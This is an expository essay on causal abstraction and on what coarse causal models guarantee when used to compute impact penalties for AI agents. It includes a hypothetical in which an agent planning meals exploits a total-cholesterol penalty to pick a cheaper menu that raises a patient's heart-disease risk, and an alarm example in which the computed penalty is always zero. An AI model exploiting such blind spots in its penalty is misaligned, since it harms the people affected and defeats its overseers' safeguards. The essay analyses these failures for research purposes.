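# Causal abstraction: when a coarse causal model faithfully summarizes a fine one, and what that guarantees for impact penalties

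## Causal models at two levels of detail, and the question about impact penalties

Causal abstraction is the theory of when a causal model with few, coarse variables can stand in for a detailed model of the same system. For example, a litre of gas contains about 10²² molecules, but an engineer can correctly predict what heating it will do by reasoning about temperature and pressure. The coarse model must correctly predict what would happen if somebody changed something in the system, and fitting data from an undisturbed system is not enough. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) turns this requirement into a definition, and *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) proposes a series of stricter ones. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) applies the theory to the question of when a human-readable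 algorithm faithfully describes what a neural network computes.

AI safety researchers also use coarse descriptions, in impact penalties. An impact penalty is an amount subtracted from an AI agent's reward, proportional to how far the agent's action moves the world from some baseline. Nobody can compute that distance over every particle, so designers compute it over summary variables. They hope that an agent that doesn't change these variables also doesn't change what they represent. Causal abstraction seems like the natural way to find out when that hope is reasonable.

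### Variables, equations and contexts

A structural causal model is a set of variables, each with an equation that gives its value from other variables and from outside factors. Rubenstein and colleagues offer a small one, a room with a window and two light bulbs. B₁ and B₂ record whether each bulb is on (1) or off (0), and L records whether the room is light:

B₁ = E₁
B₂ = E₂
L = 1 if any of B₁, B₂ or E₃ is 1, otherwise L = 0

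E₁, E₂ and E₃ are the exogenous variables, the outside factors for which the model has no equations. E₁ and E₂ could be switches that someone else controls, and E₃ could be daylight. Each is 1 with probability one half, independently of the others. A context, written u, is one setting of all three, so this model has eight contexts. Within a context, the equations determine every remaining value.

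An intervention sets chosen variables to chosen values and leaves every other equation as it was. For example, taking out bulb 1 replaces B₁ = E₁ with B₁ = 0. The outcome of intervention i in context u, written M(u, i), is the values that all the non-exogenous variables take. In the context where switch 1 is on, switch 2 is off and it is night, the room is light if nobody intervenes and dark if somebody takes out bulb 1. If it is day instead, the room is light in both cases.

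The model also comes with a list of allowed interventions. Here there are four: do nothing, take out one bulb, take out the other, or take out both. Beckers and Halpern describe the allowed interventions as the ones that the modeller cares about for some reason, for instance because they are feasible. Two models need to agree only about the interventions on the list, so a longer list makes agreement harder.

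Taking out a bulb is a hard intervention because it replaces the bulb's equation with a constant. A soft intervention replaces the equation with another that may still depend on other variables. For example, an electrician who rewires bulb 1 to come on when its switch is off replaces B₁ = E₁ with B₁ = 1 − E₁. Installing a thermostat is also a soft intervention, because it makes the heating depend on the temperature instead of fixing it at one setting. The early theory of abstraction covered only hard interventions. *Causal Abstraction with Soft Interventions* (2022) pointed this out and began extending the theory to soft ones.

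Interventions are operations on a model's equations, but people and machines perform actions, so somebody has to specify which actions count as which interventions. For example, flipping a switch and unscrewing a bulb both implement B₁ = 0. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) shows that this choice can make a model impossible to refute by experiment. If a modeller accepts an action as setting B₁ to 0 only when the results fit the model's own definition of that intervention, every model that fits the undisturbed data passes every test.

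### Comparing distributions and comparing within a context

If we assign probabilities to the contexts, each intervention yields a distribution of outcomes. In the light-bulb model, the room is light with probability 7/8 if nobody intervenes, 3/4 if somebody removes bulb 1, and 1/2 if somebody removes both bulbs. Comparing these probabilities is an interventional comparison. In a counterfactual comparison, we hold the context fixed and ask what would have happened in that particular case if the action had been different.

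The two comparisons can give completely different results. After the electrician's rewiring, bulb 1 is still on half the time, independently of everything else, and every combination of values of B₁, B₂ and L has the same probability as before, so an interventional comparison shows no change. Yet bulb 1 is in the opposite state in all eight contexts, and in the two where bulb 2 is off and it is night, the room changes from light to dark or from dark to light. In general, the share of contexts (weighted by probability) in which two actions lead to different outcomes is at least as large as the gap between an outcome's probabilities under the two actions, and it can be much larger.

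The right comparison depends on the purpose. A planner choosing a policy for a large population may need only the distributions, but someone asking what an agent did to a particular room or patient is asking about a single context.

### Total cholesterol, a coarse variable that fails

Micro-variables are the variables of the detailed model, and macro-variables are summaries of them. Total cholesterol is the standard example of a bad summary. Blood carries cholesterol in two forms, low-density lipoprotein (LDL), which raises the risk of heart disease, and high-density lipoprotein (HDL), which is assumed here to lower it. According to Rubenstein and colleagues, researchers assigned patients to diets to change their total cholesterol, and some experiments found that a higher total increased heart disease while others found the reverse. The experiments had treated diets that raised the total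 through LDL and diets that raised it through HDL as the same intervention.

Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, gave the example hypothetical numbers:

| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0.4 |
| high | low | medium | 0.1 |
| low | high | medium | 0.8 |
| high | high | high | 0.3 |

Suppose a patient has low levels of both HDL and LDL. One diet raises HDL and another raises LDL. Each moves total cholesterol from low to medium, but the HDL diet cuts the risk from 0.4 to 0.1 and the LDL diet doubles it to 0.8. The effect of raising total cholesterol to medium is therefore undefined until someone specifies how it is raised. Spirtes and Scheines call such a manipulation ambiguous, and think the most informative honest answer is the whole range of effects.

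More data about the total will not solve this problem. In the hypothetical population, a fifth of people have high HDL and, independently, two fifths have high LDL. Among people with a medium total, the share with heart disease is about 0.61. That figure describes the mixture of people with a medium total, but it is wrong for anyone on either diet. A randomized trial does not solve the problem either if all its patients follow the LDL diet. The result would be 0.8, with no sign that it depended on the diet.

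The same ambiguity shows up within single contexts. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2025) gives a full structural causal model of a variant in which a person gets heart disease exactly when LDL is high and HDL is low, except that an outside factor reverses the result in one context in ten. Setting LDL high and HDL low gives a risk of 0.9, and the opposite setting gives 0.1, although total cholesterol is the same in both cases. The gap between the distributions is 0.8, but in every context, including the reversed ones, one setting produces the disease and the other does not.

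Actual trials tend to test a particular way of changing cholesterol. In the Scandinavian Simvastatin Survival Study, 4,444 patients with coronary heart disease received either a placebo or simvastatin, a drug that lowers LDL. Over a median of 5.4 years, 622 patients on placebo and 431 on the drug had major coronary events. *Causal discernment and the direction of clinical research* (2026) treats this difference as the total effect of being assigned simvastatin, through all the routes by which the drug acts, including lowering LDL. The result is good evidence about simvastatin, but it does not measure the effect of "lowering total cholesterol".

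A total can still be useful if fewer interventions are allowed. If doctors change total cholesterol only by prescribing diets with comparable effects on LDL and HDL, then replacing the two variables with their total loses less accuracy, as *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (2021) notes. A total also works when the risk doesn't depend on what makes it up. In a second set of numbers from Spirtes and Scheines, the risk is 0.3 at a medium total whichever form of cholesterol is responsible, so the total has a definite effect on heart disease.

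Even then, the total is a safe summary only for heart disease. The model also includes "Disease 1", which depends on HDL alone, with a risk of 0.2 when HDL is low and 0.9 when it is high. Raising the total to medium still has no definite effect on that disease. A summary that is adequate for one consequence can therefore be inadequate for another, which is a problem for anyone who wants it to stand in for consequences in general.

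### The general form of an impact penalty

Most proposed impact penalties share one formula. Treat the agent's action as an intervention i, and let i₀ be the baseline, often the agent doing nothing. The agent then maximizes

task reward − λ · d( M(u, i), M(u, i₀) )

where d is a distance between outcomes and λ ≥ 0 is a weight that sets how much impact matters relative to the task. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, treat the baseline, the distance and the weight as three separate design decisions. The form is still in use: Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, subtract from an agent's task score a multiple of how far its action departs from a cautious default.

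Two examples from *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) show why side effects are penalized rather than prohibited. A robot crossing a room can take the shortest path and break a vase, or walk around it. A robot making an omelette has to break eggs. Suppose the short path is worth 1 extra point, the omelette is worth 20, and the penalty for either kind of breakage is 5 after weighting. The first robot walks around the vase and the second breaks the eggs, which a ban on all irreversible change would have prevented.

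The baseline usually describes a world without the agent's influence. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) uses the world in which the AI was never switched on. Similarly, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) counts an agent's performance as detrimental if it falls below the value attained with no agent deployed.

As written, the formula compares outcomes within one context, and a designer who does not know the context can average over contexts. Armstrong and Levinstein instead compare the probabilities of different worlds given that the AI is on with their probabilities given that it is off, though they mention counterfactual versions as an alternative. A penalty that compares distributions would be zero for the electrician who rewired bulb 1.

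Armstrong and Levinstein argue against letting d range over everything, because every action, and every failure to act, rearranges particles across the whole future that it can influence. If d counts particles, making tea and causing a catastrophe both have a vast impact, and the penalty does not separate them. Yet it matters little whether a president's atoms are slightly further to the left. They propose describing the world by a large number of chosen variables and treating worlds that agree on all of them as the same. Some coarse-graining of this sort seems unavoidable, and it brings the cholesterol problem with it.

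For example, an agent might plan a patient's meals and earn reward for cutting the grocery bill, with an impact penalty on total cholesterol. Without the agent's intervention, the patient would have high HDL and low LDL, giving a medium total and a heart-disease risk of 0.1. The cheapest menu leads to low HDL and high LDL, which raises the risk to 0.8. Because the total is still medium, its distance from the baseline is zero and there is no penalty. The agent therefore chooses the harmful menu to save money, without any intent to harm the patient.

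Adding heart disease to the variables that d covers fixes the problem if the agent forecasts the disease with a model that separates LDL from HDL. An agent that forecasts from total cholesterol alone has no correct figure to put into the formula because, as in the diet experiments, the effect of a change in total cholesterol depends on how much of the change is LDL and how much is HDL.

Let M_L be the micro-model, M_H the macro-model, and τ the function that maps each micro-state to a macro-state. A designer computes the penalty as the distance between the macro-states τ(M_L(u, i)) and τ(M_L(u, i₀)), or between M_H's forecasts of them. The general question is when a small penalty guarantees that the micro-states M_L(u, i) and M_L(u, i₀) are also close, at least in the respects that people care about.

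The guarantee can fail in two ways. M_H may forecast the macro-state wrongly, so that the computed penalty is small even though the actual change in the macro-state is large. Or the forecast may be exact, but τ may have discarded the detail that caused the damage, as it did with the menu. The formal conditions of causal abstraction concern forecasts, and it is much less obvious whether they limit the discarded detail at all.

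## Exact transformations: requiring the two levels to agree on interventions

The weakest of these formal conditions is the exact transformation, which Rubenstein and colleagues introduced. Alongside the abstraction map τ, it uses an intervention map ω, which turns each allowed micro-intervention into an allowed macro-intervention. Write P_L(i) for the distribution of micro-states under intervention i, and P_H(j) for the distribution of macro-states under macro-intervention j. If we draw a micro-state from P_L(i) and apply τ to it, the result has a distribution over macro-states, written τ(P_L(i)). The macro-model M_H is an exact transformation of the micro-model M_L if

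τ(P_L(i)) = P_H(ω(i)) for every allowed micro-intervention i

and if ω is also surjective and order-preserving. Surjective means that every allowed macro-intervention comes from at least one micro-intervention, so there is always some way to carry it out in the detailed system. Order preservation takes longer to explain, and it is easier to see why it matters once the equation is clear.

### Two routes to the same distribution

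Beckers and Halpern describe the equation as requiring that two ways of computing the effect of a micro-intervention give the same distribution over the coarse variables. The first is to intervene in the detailed model, work out the distribution of all its variables, and summarize it with τ. The second is to translate the intervention with ω and run the coarse model under the translated intervention.

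Take the room with two light bulbs, and suppose we only want to know whether any bulb is on (B) and whether the room is light (L). Then τ replaces the two bulb variables with B and keeps L. A natural macro-model is

B = F₁
L = 1 if B or F₂ is 1, otherwise L = 0

where F₁ is 1 with probability 3/4 and F₂, independently, is 1 with probability 1/2. Now take out both bulbs. In the micro-model only daylight is left, so the room is light half the time, and τ gives "no bulb on, light" and "no bulb on, dark" with probability 1/2 each. Going the other way, ω translates the action into B = 0, L then equals F₂, and the probabilities are the same. The two routes also agree if nobody intervenes.

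They stop agreeing if we allow someone to take out just one bulb. The micro-model gives these probabilities:

| Intervention | Some bulb on, light | No bulb on, light | No bulb on, dark |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| take out bulb 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| take out both | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

A hard intervention on the macro-model fixes B or L at one value. Taking out bulb 1 fixes neither, and neither does doing nothing in the micro-model, so ω would have to map both to "do nothing". But the first two rows differ, so no macro-model over B and L, whatever its equations, is an exact transformation once taking out bulb 1 is on the list of interventions.

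Larger models have the same problem. Beckers and Halpern describe an election with 99 voters in three groups of 33, where a campaign can air one or both of two advertisements. A coarse model with each group's vote total and the winner is an exact transformation if interventions are allowed only on the advertisements. If someone can also fix voter 3's vote, it is unclear which macro-intervention corresponds to this, since the group's total still depends on the other 32 voters.

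### Why the intervention map has to preserve order

Interventions have a natural order. Intervention i comes below j if j makes all the settings that i makes, and possibly more. For example, taking out bulb 1 comes below taking out both bulbs, because we can take out bulb 1 and then bulb 2 without putting anything back. The map ω preserves order if, whenever i comes below j, ω(i) comes below ω(j) or equals it. The converse need not hold. If it did, ω could never send two micro-interventions to the same macro-intervention, and merging interventions like this is one of the main ways a coarse model gets simpler.

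Rubenstein and colleagues give two examples of what goes wrong without this requirement. In both, the micro-model has X₃ = X₁ + X₂ + E₃, and the macro-model keeps only the sum Y₁ = X₁ + X₂ and the result Y₂ = X₃. We can think of X₁ and X₂ as the forces with which two people push a cart, and X₃ as its acceleration.

Suppose the first person pushes with a random force E₁ and the second with −E₁, so the net force is always zero. Suppose also that in the macro-model the net force Y₁ is random, with the same distribution as E₁. Then the undisturbed micro-model matches the macro-model under the intervention Y₁ = 0. If the second person lets go (X₂ = 0), the net force is E₁, which matches the undisturbed macro-model. So the equation is satisfied by an ω that translates "do nothing" as "set the net force to zero" and "the second person lets go" as "do nothing". With this ω, anyone using the macro-model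 would conclude that somebody had intervened when nobody had. Order preservation excludes it, because doing nothing comes below the second person letting go in the micro-model, but setting the net force to zero does not come below doing nothing in the macro-model.

Requiring only that ω translate "do nothing" as "do nothing" isn't enough. Suppose the first person always pushes with force 1 and the second with a random force. If the second person lets go, the net force is 1. If the first person then lets go as well, it is 0. At the fine level, the second step keeps the first intervention and adds another, but ω has to translate the two stages as "set the net force to 1" and "set the net force to 0", which conflict at the coarse level.

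I think the first example is more worrying than the second, because in the second every forecast is right and the only errors are in keeping track of further steps.

*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) sets out a general theory that includes exact transformations but does not require the intervention map to preserve order. That seems fine for a single decision, but someone who plans in stages needs order preservation. Without it, the macro-model may wrongly imply that the next step would undo the last one.

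Exact transformations also compose. If M_H is an exact transformation of M_L, and a coarser model is an exact transformation of M_H, then the coarsest model is an exact transformation of M_L. The proof composes the two τ maps and the two ω maps. The combined ω is still surjective and order-preserving, and the distributions match at each stage, so they match overall. A modeller can therefore simplify a large model in small steps and check each step separately.

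### Dropping variables

Rubenstein and colleagues prove that three common kinds of simplification are exact. The most basic is leaving variables out. If a variable appears in no other variable's equation, the modeller can delete it, and ω removes it from every intervention that sets it. If the model has no causal cycles, the modeller can also remove any variable that no allowed intervention sets, by substituting its equation into the equations that use it.

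For example, hot weather increases both ice-cream sales and the number of swimmers. If nobody can intervene on the weather, we can drop it as a variable and treat it as an outside factor in the other two equations. Sales and swimmers still rise and fall together because their equations share a source of noise, although neither affects the other. Rubenstein and colleagues therefore allow the outside factors of different variables to be dependent. Many textbooks assume they are independent, but under that assumption removing a common cause would usually make the model invalid.

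### Averaging

The second result concerns averages. The micro-model has n causes W₁, …, W_n and m effects Z₁, …, Z_m, with

W_j = E_j
Z_i = A_i1 W₁ + … + A_in W_n + F_i

where A is a matrix with m rows and n columns. The allowed interventions are to do nothing, to set all the W's, to set all the Z's, or to set both groups. The macro-model has just two variables, the mean of the W's and the mean of the Z's. It is an exact transformation if every column of A sums to the same number a.

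The derivation is short. Column j of A lists the effects of W_j on each of the Z's, so one extra unit of W_j adds a to the sum of the Z's, whichever j we choose. The sum of the Z's is therefore a times the sum of the W's, plus noise. The sum of the W's is n times their mean, and dividing by m gives the mean of the Z's:

mean of Z = (an/m) · mean of W + mean of F

For a numerical example, take n = 3, m = 2 and

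A = [[1, 2, 0], [1, 0, 2]]

Each column sums to 2 (1 + 1, 2 + 0 and 0 + 2), so a = 2 and the coefficient is 2 · 3/2 = 3. Without the noise, setting W = (3, 0, 0), which has mean 1, gives Z = (3, 3), which has mean 3. Setting W = (0, 3, 0), which also has mean 1, gives Z = (6, 0), which also has mean 3.

The original paper gives the coefficient as a/m in both the theorem and the proof. That coefficient would be 1 here and would predict a mean of 1. Beckers and Halpern give the correct coefficient, an/m. The error doesn't affect the theorem's main point, that a macro-model of this form exists.

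If we change the last entry of A from 2 to 0, the columns sum to 2, 2 and 0. Setting W = (0, 0, 3) now gives Z = (0, 0), while W = (3, 0, 0) still gives (3, 3). The mean of W is 1 in both cases, so the mean of W no longer determines the mean of Z. This is a linear example of the same problem we saw with total cholesterol.

### Equilibria, and where causal cycles come from

The third result concerns systems that settle down over time. Suppose two shops each set tomorrow's price at half of the other shop's price today, plus 3. If both start at 0, their prices go 0, 3, 4.5, 5.25 and so on towards 6. The micro-model has a variable for each shop on each day. The macro-model has only the long-run prices Y₁ and Y₂, with equations

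Y₁ = ½Y₂ + 3
Y₂ = ½Y₁ + 3

whose solution is 6 for both. If a regulator holds the first shop's price at 2 for good, the second shop's price settles at 4. The macro-model gives the same answer if we replace its first equation with Y₁ = 2.

In the general version, the state at time t + 1 is A times the state at time t plus a noise term E, which is random but stays the same at every time step. A has to be a contraction, meaning that applying it brings any two states closer together by at least some fixed proportion. This guarantees that the system converges. The equilibrium equation for each variable is then

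Y_i = (sum over j ≠ i of A_ij Y_j + E_i) / (1 − A_ii)

and the allowed interventions hold chosen variables at constant values for all time.

The macro-model for the shops is cyclic because each price depends on the other. Cyclic causal models are hard to interpret on their own, since we can't read their equations as a sequence of events in which causes come before effects. Here the micro-model provides that sequence, because every arrow in it points from one day to the next. The cycle appears only because τ discards the dates.

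These results also suggest that exactness guarantees little about discarded detail. In the cholesterol model, no other variable depends on heart disease, so a model that leaves out heart disease is an exact transformation. In the averaging example, changing W from (3, 0, 0) to (0, 3, 0) leaves both means unchanged, even though one of the Z's doubles and the other falls to zero. An impact penalty on the two means would be zero, and the macro-model's forecast would be correct.

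### Unrelated models that count as exact transformations

Beckers and Halpern argue that the definition is too weak even as a condition on forecasts, because any two models can be exact transformations of each other if their probabilities and allowed interventions are chosen suitably. For example, suppose a model of a room and a model of the tides each give a single context probability 1 and allow only the empty intervention. Each model then has one certain outcome. One τ can send every state of the tides to the room's outcome, and another can send every state of the room to the tides' outcome. In each direction, both sides of the equation put probability 1 on the same state, as the definition requires.

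The trick works because the equation doesn't constrain the macro-model in contexts with probability zero or under interventions that are not on the list. If only a few contexts have positive probability, or a few interventions are allowed, almost any macro-model satisfies the equation.

This can also happen outside degenerate cases. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2024) gives an example with plenty of randomness and a long list of interventions. An alarm responds to earthquakes and to smoke, each of which occurs with probability 1/2. A third fair coin, U_A, determines whether the alarm works properly or does the opposite. The coarse model replaces earthquake and smoke with one variable, D, which is 1 if either occurs.

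The sensible macro-model makes the alarm depend on D and the coin. In a second macro-model, the alarm copies the coin and D has no effect on it. Because the coin is fair, the alarm rings half the time in both macro-models and in the micro-model, whether or not there is a disaster. The second macro-model is therefore also an exact transformation of the micro-model, despite lacking the causal arrow from D to the alarm. This is true even if the allowed interventions include causing an earthquake, causing smoke, preventing both, and setting the alarm.

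Xia and Bareinboim show that τ can be close to nonsense if we allow only the empty intervention. For example, it can define "disaster" as "there is no earthquake or the alarm is ringing", and "alarm" as "there is smoke". The probabilities match because "disaster" still has probability 3/4 and "alarm" 1/2, and the two are still independent.

The missing arrow would matter to an impact penalty that compares outcomes within a context. Suppose an agent is penalized for changing whether the alarm rings, relative to a baseline with no earthquake and no smoke in the building. If the agent starts a fire, the alarm changes in every context, from silent to ringing if it works normally and from ringing to silent if it works backwards. The macro-model without the arrow predicts no change in any context, so the penalty computed from it is always zero.

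Buchholz, Park and Schölkopf (2024), in *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces*, reply that this kind of masking is an artefact of structural causal models, where one distribution over outside factors determines what happens both undisturbed and under intervention. In their alternative, a causal space, the modeller directly specifies the distribution that results from setting each group of variables, without equations or outside factors. They also consider all possible interventions, so nobody can hide a difference by leaving some out.

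This reply is fair for anyone who only needs distributions, but it does not help with the alarm. The two macro-models give the same distribution under every intervention, so they correspond to the same causal space, which does not represent the difference between them. A penalty that compares what happened with what would have happened in the same context depends on that difference.

### Uniform transformations

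Beckers and Halpern's first repair stops the modeller from choosing a convenient distribution. M_H is a *uniform transformation* of M_L if, with τ and ω fixed, for every distribution over micro-contexts, some distribution over macro-contexts makes M_H an exact transformation of M_L.

This rules out the alarm model with the missing arrow but allows the sensible macro-model. Under the distribution in which U_A is certain to be 0, the alarm always works properly, so it is certain to ring if we cause a disaster and certain to stay silent if we prevent one. In the macro-model without the arrow, the alarm has the same probability of ringing in both cases, whatever distribution we give its coin.

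The definition looks hard to check, since there are infinitely many distributions. Beckers and Halpern's Theorem 3.8 replaces it with a condition on single contexts. M_H is a uniform transformation of M_L exactly when there is a function τ_U from micro-contexts to macro-contexts such that

τ(M_L(u, i)) = M_H(τ_U(u), ω(i)) for every micro-context u and every allowed intervention i

One direction is easy to prove. Given such a function τ_U, we can take any distribution over micro-contexts and use the distribution that τ_U induces over macro-contexts. The two routes agree in every context, so they agree in distribution.

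For the other direction, choose a micro-context u and give it probability 1, so that each intervention has only one possible outcome. By uniformity, some distribution over macro-contexts reproduces all these outcomes. For each intervention, then, the macro-contexts that give the right outcome have total probability 1. If there are only countably many interventions, the macro-contexts that give the right outcome for all of them also have total probability 1, so there must be at least one. Let τ_U(u) be one of these, and repeat for every u.

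The averaging example allows uncountably many interventions, because the W's can take any real values, but we can still write the function down directly. It sends the outside factors E and F to their means. For the alarm, τ_U records whether the outside factors produce an earthquake or smoke, and leaves the coin unchanged.

Theorem 3.8 provides the guarantee that a within-context penalty needs from its forecasts. The agent's action and the baseline share a micro-context u, so they also share the macro-context τ_U(u), and the macro-model forecasts both coarse outcomes correctly from it. The distance between the forecasts therefore equals the true distance between the coarse outcomes. An exact transformation does not guarantee this, as the alarm example shows. Even when the theorem applies, the agent has to know which macro-context it is in or average over the possibilities.

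For some systems, researchers can also prove uniformity without first guessing a macro-model. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar, 2026) studies systems whose micro-variables affect one another only through a few hidden factors, as many genes or neurons might act through a few shared functions. Each factor is a fixed function of some of the micro-variables, with no noise of its own. The paper proves that the model over the factors is a uniform transformation of the model over the micro-variables. Intuitively, one micro-variable can affect another only through a factor, so the factors carry all the information needed to forecast their own future values.

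### What uniformity still lets through

By Beckers and Halpern's own theorem, uniformity does not exclude the example of two arbitrary models with one certain outcome each, although they say it does. The τ in that example sends every micro-state to the same macro-state, so we can let τ_U send every micro-context to the one macro-context that produces that macro-state, and the equation holds. To exclude the example, we have to require that τ itself be surjective, meaning that every macro-state is the image of some micro-state. Saulus and colleagues include this requirement in their definition of an exact transformation, but the 2017 and 2019 definitions don't.

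In a second counterexample of theirs, τ is the identity. In one model, a switch X₁ and a lamp X₂ are wired together, so that X₂ = X₁. In the other, they are not connected, and each depends on its own outside factor. The only allowed interventions in the wired model set the switch. Those in the unconnected model set both the switch and the lamp, always to the same value. Let ω translate "set the switch to 1" as "set the switch and the lamp to 1", and likewise for 0. Each allowed intervention and its translation then lead to the same state in every context. Each model is therefore a uniform transformation of the other, although the switch controls the lamp in only one of them.

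Beckers and Halpern concede that there is no problem if we use only the interventions on the two lists, but an agent may use others. If the real system is the unconnected one and the agent flips only the switch, the wired model's forecast for the lamp will be wrong. They trace the fault to ω. If τ leaves every state unchanged, ω should leave every intervention unchanged too, but here it changes at least one.

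In their remaining example, the "coarse" model contains more detail than the fine one. It extends an arbitrary model with a switch X* that affects every other variable. When X* = 1, the original equations hold, and when X* = 0, the equations can be anything. The map τ adds "X* = 1" to each state of the original model, and no interventions on X* are allowed. For any distribution over the original contexts, we can give the extended model the same distribution and make X* = 1 certain. The extended model is therefore a uniform transformation of the original, whatever its equations are when X* = 0. Requiring τ to be surjective excludes this case as well, since τ never maps a state of the original model to one with X* = 0.

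*Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) calls exact transformation "arguably too flexible" because of these examples. It instead uses τ-abstraction, which requires τ to be surjective and derives ω from τ.

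## Tau-abstraction and constructive abstraction: letting the state map fix the interventions

Beckers and Halpern derive ω from τ so that modellers cannot choose a convenient one. The modeller's choice of how micro-states translate into macro-states then also determines how interventions translate.

### Deriving the intervention map

An intervention restricts the states that a system can be in. Setting X₁ to 1 is compatible with every micro-state in which X₁ is 1, whatever values the other variables have. To find the macro-counterpart of an intervention, apply τ to all the micro-states compatible with it and look at the set of macro-states that results. If this set contains exactly the macro-states compatible with some macro-intervention j, then j is the counterpart. If no j fits, there is no counterpart. In symbols, write S_L(i) for the micro-states compatible with i, and S_H(j) for the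 macro-states compatible with j. The derived intervention map ω_τ is then

ω_τ(i) = j exactly when τ(S_L(i)) = S_H(j)

At most one j can satisfy this, because different macro-interventions are compatible with different sets of macro-states.

This calculation does not use the models' equations. The compatible micro-states include combinations that the equations would never produce, such as 10 votes in favour of a proposal and a recorded total of 60, because an intervention on the total could produce them.

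The election with 99 voters shows how the map works. A₁ and A₂ are the two advertisers, G₁, G₂ and G₃ are the group totals, and T is the total number of votes in favour. The macro-model replaces T with T′, which records only whether the proposal wins (T above 49).

| Micro-intervention | What it allows at the macro-level | Macro-counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| air advertisement 1 | A₁ = 1, all else free | A₁ = 1 |
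| fix all 33 votes in group 1, with 20 in favour | G₁ = 20, all else free | G₁ = 20 |
| set the total T to 60 | T′ = "wins", all else free | T′ = "wins" |
| make voter 3 vote in favour | G₁ from 1 to 33, all else free | none |
| fix 32 votes in group 1, with 20 in favour | G₁ = 20 or 21, all else free | none |

A macro-intervention either fixes G₁ at one number or leaves it free to be anything from 0 to 33. Making voter 3 vote in favour only rules out G₁ = 0, so no macro-intervention corresponds to it. If an agent bribes voter 3, an impact penalty that relies on the macro-model therefore has no forecast to use. By contrast, "set G₁ to 20" corresponds to 573,166,440 micro-interventions, one for each way of choosing 20 of the 33 voters.

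The derived map preserves order automatically. If i′ makes all the settings that i makes and more, the micro-states compatible with i′ are a proper subset of those compatible with i. Applying τ preserves inclusion, so the counterpart of i′ makes at least the settings that the counterpart of i makes.

### Tau-abstraction, strong abstraction and constructive abstraction

With ω_τ in place of a freely chosen ω, Beckers and Halpern call M_H a τ-abstraction of M_L if it meets three conditions:

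- τ is surjective.
- There is a surjective function τ_U from micro-contexts to macro-contexts such that τ(M_L(u, i)) = M_H(τ_U(u), ω_τ(i)) for every micro-context u and every allowed micro-intervention i.
- The allowed macro-interventions are exactly the counterparts of the allowed micro-interventions.

Every τ-abstraction satisfies the equation for uniform transformations, so it is also a uniform transformation and gives correct forecasts within each context. The derived map rules out the earlier switch-and-lamp counterexample, and surjectivity rules out the others.

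A τ-abstraction still depends on a list of allowed interventions, and a short list makes the definition easy to satisfy. A *strong* τ-abstraction has no such list. Every macro-intervention must be the counterpart of at least one micro-intervention, and the equation must hold for every micro-intervention that has a counterpart. Someone with a strong abstraction can therefore use the macro-model to predict the effect of any intervention on its variables.

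A *constructive* τ-abstraction is a strong τ-abstraction in which each macro-variable summarizes its own group of micro-variables. The groups do not overlap, and there may be a leftover group that τ ignores. Formally, τ splits into separate functions τ₁, …, τ_n, one for each macro-variable. In the election, G₁ depends only on votes 1 to 33, G₂ on votes 34 to 66, and so on. We can therefore set G₁ without touching any vote in G₂'s group. Beckers and Halpern expect constructive abstractions to be the most common kind in practice.

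### Useful abstractions that are not strong

Some sensible summaries aren't strong abstractions. Beckers and Halpern give the example of an object in the earth's gravity. The micro-variables are its mass m, speed v and height h, none of which affects the others. The macro-variables are its kinetic energy K = ½mv² and its potential energy P = 9.81mh. If the object has a mass of 1 kg and moves at 1 m/s at a height of 1 m, then K is 0.5 joules and P is 9.81 joules.

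Setting the mass to 2 kg doesn't restrict the macro-state at all, because a suitable speed and height can give any values of K and P at that mass. The intervention's counterpart under ω_τ is therefore "do nothing", and the macro-model predicts that both energies stay the same. But doubling this object's mass doubles them both. The problem remains if we also set the speed to 3 m/s. The counterpart is then "set K to 9", which should leave P unchanged, but P still doubles.

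The energies are a τ-abstraction if the list of interventions contains only doing nothing and setting all three micro-variables together. With that list, we can't ask what happens if somebody changes the mass alone.

The pixel grid fails for a different reason. It has 100 × 100 pixels, each black or white, and the macro-model records the number of black pixels in the upper half (UH) and in the left half (LH). Each count runs from 0 to 5,000. The 2,500 pixels in the upper-left quarter belong to both halves, so some pairs of counts are impossible, such as UH = 5,000 with LH = 0. τ is surjective only if the macro-states exclude these pairs.

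Suppose we want to set UH to 2,500 and leave LH free. To fix UH, we have to fix every pixel in the upper half, including the upper-left quarter. If 1,000 pixels in that quarter are black, LH can only be between 1,000 and 3,500, even though LH can be anything from 0 to 5,000 when UH is 2,500. So no micro-intervention corresponds to setting UH alone to 2,500. We can set both counts together by fixing all 7,500 pixels in the two halves, and with a list of such interventions the macro-model is a τ-abstraction. This model may be useful for a visual effect that depends on both counts. If we only care about the total number of black pixels among the 7,500, a macro-model with that one variable is a strong abstraction.

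### Partial interventions that translate as doing nothing

The problem with the object's mass also arises in cases that Beckers and Halpern consider unproblematic. They class the averaging model, which replaces the causes W₁, …, W_n with their mean and the effects Z₁, …, Z_m with theirs, as a constructive abstraction. They say that ω_τ is defined in this model only for interventions that set all the W's, all the Z's, both groups, or nothing.

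Their definition implies otherwise. Suppose we fix W₁ at 5. The other W's can be any real numbers, so the mean of all the W's can still be anything, and ω_τ translates the intervention as "do nothing". But fixing W₁ changes the mean in every context where W₁ would not have been 5 anyway. The equation fails, so on a literal reading the averaging model is neither a strong nor a constructive abstraction. The room with two bulbs has the same problem, since taking out bulb 1 also translates as "do nothing". The election example avoids the problem because a group has a limited number of votes, so fixing one of them always restricts the total.

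The natural repair is to translate only interventions that fix whole groups. Geiger and colleagues do this in their version of constructive abstraction, which defines the intervention map only for whole groups, so the averaging model qualifies.

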